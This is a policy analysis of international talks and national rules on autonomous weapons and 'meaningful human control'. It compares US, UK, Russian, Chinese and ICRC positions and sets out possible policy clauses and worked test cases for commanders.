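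The Post relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's public statement the following week supports the general account. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

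For a commander, the most important loss is the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. It would have given her a reason to demand test results before accepting a weapon. She can still demand them under her own country's policy, if it has one.

At least one change strengthened the text. The December draft said states "should" conduct legal reviews, but by the final evening that paragraph used "must", judging by a statement from Türkiye. Türkiye interpreted this narrowly, saying each state would conduct reviews only as its existing obligations required. It added that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control.

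Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the adopted text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. "Foundation" is probably the right word, because the text identifies the subjects a treaty would have to cover, but an inspector could not use its wording on control to decide whether a launch complied.

### How many states want a treaty?

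Estimates range from 42 states to 163, mainly because they measure different things.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the treaty's 128.

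During the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument, so it does not show that 98 governments were ready to sign one. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) put general support for a treaty at 130 countries, using data from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own research team.

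The highest figure comes from a vote on 29 October 2026, when 163 countries supported a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Five voted against and nine abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but didn't specify a binding one, so a government could vote for it and still prefer voluntary rules.

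Support in the Assembly has been broad for several years. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The main recent change is that the United States, which voted for both, switched to opposition in 2025.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to turn that support into a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, offered a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Neither plan specified what the protocol would prohibit, so states that agreed on the need for a treaty could still have seriously disagreed about its contents.

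### What do the main military powers want?

The United States and Russia both oppose a binding treaty, but they differ on human control. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and dislikes the word "control", whereas Russia accepts human control as long as each state chooses its form. In September Russia told the other parties that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions, and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". It also called discussions outside the CCW counterproductive, which is understandable because Russia has a veto within the CCW.

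China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules on new technologies within the CCW, and in September it asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. But the narrow definition it proposed in 2018 would exclude most autonomous weapons. A commander could therefore learn little from Chinese support for a ban until negotiators agreed on what it covered.

India has called a binding instrument premature and voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, but it did not join the five opponents in October 2026. Like Russia, it prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, where the states with the most advanced forces take part and India can block a decision.

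In its statement, Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus, but did not call for a treaty. It refused to define autonomous weapons partly to avoid providing a starting point for one. British officials may face some pressure at home. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty, 94% of British respondents wanted an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. But that question covers far more than meaningful human control, and respondents did not have to weigh any military disadvantages.

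Australia has also worked more on explaining existing law than on new prohibitions, for example in the draft articles it proposed with Britain and the United States. Its system of control would fit a framework of good practice more easily than a rule requiring a person to intervene in each attack.

### What does the Red Cross want in a treaty?

The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which is more definite than a general duty of control. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which the experts' draft did not include.

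For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. That would exclude bridges and civilian trucks, which become lawful targets only through their use. It would also limit where and for how long the weapons operate and how many strikes they make, keep them away from civilians, and require supervision by people who can intervene.

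Under these rules, the officer's munition might be a permitted weapon because it targets military radars, but she probably could not release it near the town. A crew could still use a ship-defence gun against missiles at sea. A drone that searched for individual soldiers would be unlawful even if it never made a mistake.

Compliance with this plan would be easier to check than compliance with "meaningful human control", because investigators can often establish what a weapon was built to attack and where it was used. The prohibition on targeting people would be the hardest part for armed forces to accept. A drone that attacks an occupied truck also kills soldiers, and negotiators would have to explain why that differs from targeting soldiers directly. The distinction is defensible because a drone that targets trucks does not have to judge whether a person is wounded or surrendering, although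 people in the truck might be.

In August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their call for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three months later, CCW states had still not agreed to negotiate them.

### How far have voluntary commitments got?

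The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia, but not Russia, China or India. The declaration covers all military AI and has no legal force. States that endorse it should conduct legal reviews, train personnel, define what each system is for, test it for those uses and be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

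Most of this resembles the Pentagon's own policy, so the declaration required little change from the United States, which wrote it. It could change more in a state that has no policy. It doesn't require meaningful human control or a person's approval of each attack, and no inspectors check whether the governments that endorsed it comply.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague the same month. China supported the first summit's call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Britain signed, but the United States and China did not.

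This record weakens the argument for using voluntary texts to keep major powers involved. They can be easier to join, but a new government can abandon them just as easily. The summits have probably been more useful for exchanging methods of testing and training than for limiting what any large military may do.

### What could a government support?

A government that wants a binding protocol can work for one in the expert group until the end of 2028. The protocol would be the CCW's sixth and would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States and Russia would not have to join, but they could block it, so the realistic aim is a text they would tolerate.

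Such a protocol might resemble the September elements, with "should" changed to "must" in some places. Even if the main powers did not join, it could require other states to test updates, train commanders and investigate mistakes. A government would probably gain more by pressing for a few checkable duties than by arguing about the adjective before "control". For example, the government could propose that every order to use an autonomous weapon specify the target type, area, duration and maximum number of attacks. Russia accepted in 2021 that such limits could help forces comply with the law, though it has resisted making them compulsory.

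A weak protocol could give weak practice official approval, because a state could defend a poorly controlled weapon by pointing out that it meets the treaty. If the only text Russia will allow adds nothing to existing law, a government should be willing to refuse it.

A non-binding framework would be quicker to finish and easier to revise as weapons change. It could contain model training programs, common test methods and a format for telling allies about a weapon's limits. These would help an Australian commander who receives a target from an ally's software and does not know whose standard applies. A group of allies could start without Russia, China or the United States, because shared procedures are useful to the forces that adopt them. The framework would do little to protect civilians from an army that ignored it.

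Outside the CCW, states could negotiate a treaty under rules that allow a vote. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Ninety-four states signed the cluster munitions treaty when it opened, close to the number that Stop Killer Robots counted in November. States could also take a draft to the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later, so a power that stays out at first may join later.

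Løvold thinks states that want to protect people from AI weapons now have to look outside the CCW. Members of a separate treaty could prohibit weapons that target people, set firm limits on the rest and refuse to export anything that broke the rules. Løvold's argument is persuasive for states seeking strong prohibitions, but a separate treaty would not stop Russia from using the V2U in Ukraine. It might also lose members who felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined.

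Autonomous weapons would also be harder to inspect than mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two identical drones may differ only in the software that selects their targets. Treaty members would need to keep records of software versions and approved modes, and decide how much of this sensitive information to share with one another. Members allied with the United States would also have to decide what their troops may do in joint operations. The cluster munitions treaty permits joint operations with states that have not joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause.

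A country can make a national declaration without other countries' agreement. It could promise not to field weapons that select people as targets, or publish the conditions under which it would use any autonomous weapon. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and more than 30 countries later made similar promises, though Russia and China did not. Outsiders would find it harder to verify a promise about autonomous weapons, because they can track the debris from an anti-satellite test but cannot see a change in a drone's targeting software.

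A declaration can still change how a country's own forces behave if the government turns it into orders. It could also take effect while the Geneva talks continue, and give the country's diplomats a tested text to offer other states. Its main weakness is that a later government, or the same government if it were losing a war, could withdraw it within a day.

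## What would a country have to write into policy if it adopted the standard?

A country that adopted meaningful human control as a standard would have to specify in its policy which weapons the standard covers, what a commander must do before using one, and what happens if she doesn't. Without these clauses the standard would give officers very little guidance, though reasonable officials could disagree about what most of them should say.

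### Which weapons does the policy cover?

The scope clause should describe what a weapon does, without mentioning how well people control it. The UK Government instead defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A policy with that scope would cover almost nothing, because a ministry satisfied with its own controls would conclude that none of its weapons qualify.

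A country could instead cover any weapon that can select and attack targets after activation, and apply the conditions only while a crew is using that ability. The crew of a ship's gun would then need no special order as long as they chose each target themselves. The clause should also settle whether mines count, since the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes them.

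The harder choice is whether to cover AI decision-support systems. Leaving them out keeps the policy short and avoids putting intelligence databases through a process designed for munitions. But then the policy would not apply to an officer who approves 90 computer-generated targets in half an hour. A reasonable compromise is to exempt the software from the rules on weapons but add one clause requiring anyone who approves a target it proposes to have grounds independent of the software for believing the target is lawful.

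### What are the minimum conditions?

Most accounts of meaningful human control share five conditions, which a policy could turn into a rule like this one. Nobody may activate an autonomous weapon unless:

1. a named commander has ordered its use, and the order sets the target types, area, duration and maximum number of attacks;
2. that commander can explain what else might trigger the weapon and who may be nearby, using information that will stay current until the weapon stops;
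3. testers have tried the same software version in similar conditions, and the commander has seen the results;
4. everyone using the weapon has trained on its limitations as well as its controls;
5. the unit and the weapon will keep enough records for investigators to reconstruct the attack.

The main choice is whether to add a stop clause, which would require that a person be able to switch the weapon off at any time while it is searching for targets. This would protect people who arrive after launch, whom even a careful plan may miss. The case against it is that the policy would prohibit using a munition with no radio link, even in an empty desert, and that an enemy could make other munitions unusable by jamming their radio links. Horowitz and Scharre also argued that there is little precedent in war for requiring people to be able to abort or retarget a weapon after launch.

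If the policy requires a way to stop the weapon only "where feasible", a force could avoid the duty by buying munitions without radios. A country that chooses that wording should make officials justify the lack of a radio link before they buy the weapon, when they can still choose another.

### Who has which duty?

A rule for commanders can also force designers to change a weapon, though sometimes very late. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the British air-launched missile Brimstone, an early version of which could only search for targets by itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. If policy had given designers their own duty, the problem would have come up before the missile entered service.

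| Person | Duty | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Build controls that let a commander set every limit in the order | The weapon cannot reliably keep to those limits |
| Tester | Report error rates for each software version and setting, and which objects cause the errors | The evidence does not cover the proposed use |
| Commander | Set the limits for this attack and judge whether it is lawful | She cannot explain what the weapon might attack |
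| Operator | Enter the limits, watch the weapon where possible and stop it if agreed warning signs appear | The situation no longer matches the order |

The policy has to settle whether one person must both understand the weapon and answer for its use. If nobody does both, each person in the table can assume that somebody else has checked. But no commander can know the software as well as its engineers do. One solution is for the tester to sign a short summary of the weapon's weaknesses, and for the commander to sign that she has understood it. The tester then answers for any errors in the summary. The American directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained, but does not require a similar certificate for commanders.

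A country would also have to decide whether a weapon must explain its decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it must, and in 2019 they acknowledged that deep neural networks, the basis of much modern image recognition, mostly could not. They concluded that weapons without this ability are incompatible with meaningful human control. For a munition that nobody watches, the requirement would be a heavy restriction with little benefit, because nobody would read the explanation in time. Reliable test results would be more useful. The requirement makes more sense for software that proposes targets to a person. For missile defence, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a simpler display that colours incoming objects according to how closely they resemble known projectiles.

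### Who sees the records?

Armed forces have good reason to keep some records secret. An enemy who learned which objects confuse a weapon would build decoys that look like them. But if only the ministry sees the records, outsiders have to trust that the policy works.

Outsiders may learn little about how such a policy is applied, as has happened in the United States. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created in 2012, and that an official had declined to tell campaigners whether any had. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the Pentagon still disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive.

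Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a proposal for an international treaty under which states would record every engagement. They would give these records to an inspection body on request if there were enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation. A country could set up a similar system on its own, using an inspector with security clearance. The ministry could also publish how many weapons it approved, exempted and suspended each year, without naming them.

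### Who can grant an exception, and what follows a breach?

A country can write exceptions for whole classes of weapon or grant them case by case. Class exceptions are quicker and more predictable, which matters to a navy that needs its guns ready immediately. But officials may stretch a class to fit a weapon it was never meant for. The American system exempts four classes from senior review and requires officials to document that a weapon belongs to one of them, before development and again before fielding. Even so, Human Rights Watch asked who decides whether a review is necessary.

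A country could reserve class exceptions for supervised defence against missiles, drones and other equipment. A named minister or senior official would grant every other exception, which would expire after perhaps 90 days and be reported to the legislature. No commander should be able to grant her own exception. Since a captain under missile attack can't wait for a minister's approval, her orders must permit the automatic mode before she sails.

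The policy should define a breach by what people did, whether or not anyone was hurt. Launching a weapon on day-old information about civilians is a breach even if the weapon hits an enemy radar. The American definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force used against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. That is a sensible trigger for an investigation, but it would miss a careless launch that happened to hit the intended target.

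The policy could suspend a weapon automatically after any attack on a civilian or friendly target, to stop a fault from killing again. In other cases, a more senior commander could decide whether to suspend it, which would avoid disarming a fleet over a clerical error. Penalties should depend on what the person knew. An incomplete form may call for retraining, while a deliberate launch outside the limits may call for disciplinary action. If the policy punishes every lapse severely, crews will stop reporting near misses.

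### Three test cases

A captain at sea expects a missile attack. She orders the ship's gun into automatic mode for 20 minutes, in a sector that her staff have checked for airliners and friendly aircraft, with a sailor at the console. The gun and its crew have passed their tests. This use of the gun meets all five conditions and the stop clause.

Horowitz and Scharre say people control such a weapon when they write its rules of engagement, when they switch it on and when they supervise it. In 2015 they counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this kind. The captain would fail the standard if she left the console unattended, or kept the mode on for the whole voyage while her information about other aircraft went out of date.

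A stop clause that required commanders to be able to abort every attack would ban the gun and most artillery, because nobody can recall a shell in flight. The clause would avoid this if it required only that they be able to switch the weapon off while it is searching.

An officer plans to send one radar-hunting loitering munition over 20 square kilometres of empty plateau for 30 minutes. Her staff have confirmed that there are no civilian radars and that nobody lives nearby, and the munition has passed its tests in similar terrain. The plan meets the five conditions but fails the stop clause because the munition has no radio link.

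If she releases the same munition near the town without knowing which civilian radars are in range or who is close to them, it fails the standard with or without the stop clause. A radio link would satisfy the stop clause but would not give her the missing information.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject even the plateau launch. They accept what they call "boxed autonomy" only if the area and time are so tight that the choice of target can be traced entirely to a person. They would accept a salvo of missiles that divide up a line of tanks an operator has chosen. They have doubts about a Brimstone that searches a box for whatever it can find, although they call it a borderline case. By their test, the officer could draw her box around one known radar for five minutes, but not around 20 square kilometres where a radar might be.

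An officer might receive a list of 90 proposed targets from software and approve them all in 30 minutes, or 20 seconds each, looking only at the software's own summary. If the policy covers approvals of this kind, she fails to meet the standard because she has no independent grounds for approving any of the targets. Twenty seconds might be enough if analysts had already verified each target from other sources and she had confirmed that nothing had changed.

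A minimum time per target would be easy to enforce but would not solve the problem. At five minutes each, the list would take seven and a half hours, and she could spend all that time looking at the same summary. The Cove cites the defence analyst Peter Layton, who argues that AI favours whatever can be measured, draws people towards easier targets and encourages them to act. An officer might therefore follow a procedure and still judge badly.

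A unit could measure how often an officer misses wrong targets by adding some to the target lists used in exercises. If it added 30 and she caught them all, her superiors could be 95% confident that she would miss fewer than about one in ten, provided the planted errors resembled real ones.

### Do the American and British wordings change the result?

The table applies the rule above, with and without the stop clause, and then the American and British policies:

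| Case | Five conditions | With stop clause | American policy | British policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in automatic mode, supervised for 20 minutes | Passes | Passes | Passes, without senior review | Passes |
| Munition over the plateau, no radio link | Passes | Fails | Can pass, with senior approval or a waiver | Can pass, if its written account covers this use |
| Same munition near the town, civilians unknown | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
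| 90 targets approved without an independent check | Fails if covered | Fails if covered | No specific test | AI rules apply, but no specific test |

All of the policies allow the supervised gun. They all rule out the launch in the case of the town, because the officer cannot make the assessment that the law already requires. "Appropriate care" and "context-appropriate human involvement" are vague, but it would be hard to argue that either phrase allows her to launch without knowing who is there.

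For the munition over the plateau, however, a stop clause would change the result in both countries, because neither the American rule on time and area nor the British option of setting parameters in advance requires a radio link. Adopting the phrase "meaningful human control" without that clause would leave the result the same. Britain has already put the phrase into JSP 936, its rules for military AI, and can still approve the munition.

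The American directive does not cover the list, because the software that produces it is not a weapon system. Little would change if the software were part of a weapon. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to propose targets, and exempts it from senior review, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. It does not specify what the operator must check. The British wording on human involvement covers weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", so it does not cover a list that a person approves. JSP 936 does apply, because it covers all military AI, but an organisation could write down that an officer approves each target without ensuring that she has time to examine it.

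### Statement, directive or statute?

A statement of position is the quickest policy instrument to adopt and the easiest to reverse. In 2022 Britain dropped its old definition of autonomy, which was based on understanding higher-level intent, by publishing a new policy paper. In a response published by Article 36, British campaigners welcomed the change but complained that the government had not consulted the public and that the military was in effect telling people to "leave it to us". A statement does not bind an officer until someone turns it into orders. It can still be useful to a government that has not made up its mind. The campaigners noted that the British text was so vague that little in it would prevent ministers from joining stricter rules later.

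A ministry directive binds the whole organisation and can give each person a duty, so it suits most of the clauses above. But a minister or senior official can rewrite it without a vote. The Department of Defense, for example, left its explicit 2012 rule on lost communications links out of the 2023 text. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still covers some of what that rule covered, but designers lost a clear instruction and Congress had no say. The reviews ordered in June 2026 will give officials an opportunity each year to strengthen or weaken the directive.

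A statute binds ministers as well as soldiers, and only the legislature can repeal it. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would have put the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association, and NOTUS reported that it would also have made the Pentagon share details of its safety testing with Congress. The House committee's version in June deferred more to the Pentagon, mainly instructing it to update its own directive. But legislatures can change laws quickly. Congress passes a defence bill every year and can use it to amend the previous year's rules, and a British government with a large majority could repeal an act within weeks.

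Technical detail in a statute goes out of date, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess military operations. The law should therefore contain the few duties that a later minister would be most tempted to drop: a named commander for every launch, records, expiry dates for exceptions and reports to the legislature. A directive can explain how to carry them out. A country that can't pass a law soon should start with the directive, because a commander can use it immediately.

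### What if an ally's tool follows another standard?

The Australian commander in The Cove's scenario had to ask, under time pressure, whether she was operating to her ally's standard or her own country's. Her country should settle that in policy before she deploys. The ally's standard governs how the ally builds and uses its tools, while her own country's law, policy and rules of engagement govern what she orders, so she may have to satisfy both.

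If a commander uses an ally's weapon or software, her own minimum conditions should apply in full. She needs the software version, the test results and the known errors, and she may not get them. The American directive requires foreign sales and transfers to follow the rules on technology security and disclosure, but it does not require test records to accompany the weapon. Without those records, her country can run its own tests, limit the tool to tasks where her staff can check its output by other means, or refuse to use it. Matthew Jefferies, writing in The Cove, reminds his readers that they can refuse.

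Even good records may become less reliable if the ally changes its procedures. Gallego (2026) warned the US defence secretary that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger allies and partners as well as American troops, and asked how he would reduce the risks if the rewrite shortened testing. Any shortcut in American testing would also affect a country that relied on the results.

If a commander asks an ally to carry out a strike, her request should state the limits her own policy would require, and she should not ask for a method that policy forbids. If an ally's automatic weapon is defending her ship, she is not its user, but her staff still need to know which sector it covers and how it recognises friendly aircraft. Otherwise they could repeat the mistakes that led to the loss of the Tornado.

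Coalition air forces handle differences in national rules by giving each country a "red card" holder in the headquarters, who can refuse a mission on its behalf. This works when planners have hours to review a target. When the commander has 90 seconds, the red card holder has to decide in advance which tools, target types and areas are acceptable, and the headquarters has to write those limits into its orders.

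### Should Australia adopt the standard or only the procedures?

Jefferies treats meaningful human control as a serious legal proposal that would affect what a force buys, how it trains and who may authorise an attack, but he does not recommend it as a stand-alone standard for Australia. He argues that the American, British and NATO wordings rest on the same law and differ mainly in their procedures, training and audits. He therefore wants procedures that are consistent with the intent of meaningful human control but also fit operations with the United States and Britain, Australia's partners in the AUKUS defence pact.

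Besides the five draft procedures for units, he proposes that the defence department publish a matrix. It would combine five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI, from supporting a decision to carrying out its own recommendation. He leaves the department to write a procedure for each of the 45 cells. He admits that his procedures are stricter than Australia's current diplomatic position would comfortably allow.

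A unit could begin using this approach next week. The approach also avoids an argument with Washington over the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. A commander who has to authorise strikes with an American tool will get more help from a good checklist than from that phrase.

The case for adopting the standard as well is that procedures need a minimum that local commanders cannot lower. Jefferies would let each unit choose the threshold for a second approver, and his warning about suspect data does not stop a strike. Under pressure from an ally, a unit might set the threshold so high that a second approver is never required. A national standard would give the commander a rule to cite when she refuses and her government a reason to demand test data before it buys the tool.

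The worry about working with allies is also weaker than it seems. Britain uses the phrase in its rules and belongs to AUKUS, and the Netherlands accepted it in 2016 while remaining in NATO. A strict stop clause could cause trouble in joint operations because it would exclude some of an ally's weapons. The five conditions should cause much less trouble, since an ally that tests its weapons and trains its crews already has most of the evidence. Australia could adopt those conditions as its minimum and use Jefferies's procedures to meet them.

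### Lessons from mines and cluster munitions

Allies have fought together under different weapons treaties before. The 1997 mine ban treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in an activity it prohibits, and has no clause on joint operations. Britain and Australia therefore declared that merely taking part in operations with a non-member that used mines would not breach the treaty. Their forces could keep working with the Americans, but each government had to decide how much help counted as assistance.

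Negotiators dealt with the problem directly in the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Article 21 allows members to join military operations with countries that might use these weapons. A member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. Members must also tell their partners about their treaty obligations and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Many campaigners saw the article as a loophole, because a member might still help plan an operation in which its ally drops cluster munitions.

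A policy on human control could copy this structure. Officers could serve in a coalition whose other members follow looser rules, but they could not activate a weapon in a way that broke their own country's rules, or ask anyone else to. Their government would have to send its conditions to every partner before the operation.

A rule copied from cluster munition policy would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. An officer can recognise a cluster munition from its type, but the same loitering munition may meet her country's standard over a plateau and fail it near a town. A list of forbidden weapons would not be enough, and an ally would have to tell her the limits, software version and conditions for each mission.

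The policy should also cover an officer who commands a mixed headquarters. If she signs the order to launch an ally's munition, she could argue that she did not use it herself and that the choice of weapon was not exclusively hers. Article 21 leaves room for that argument. The policy should rule it out by treating her signature as use, because her decision to launch is the human judgement that the standard is meant to protect.
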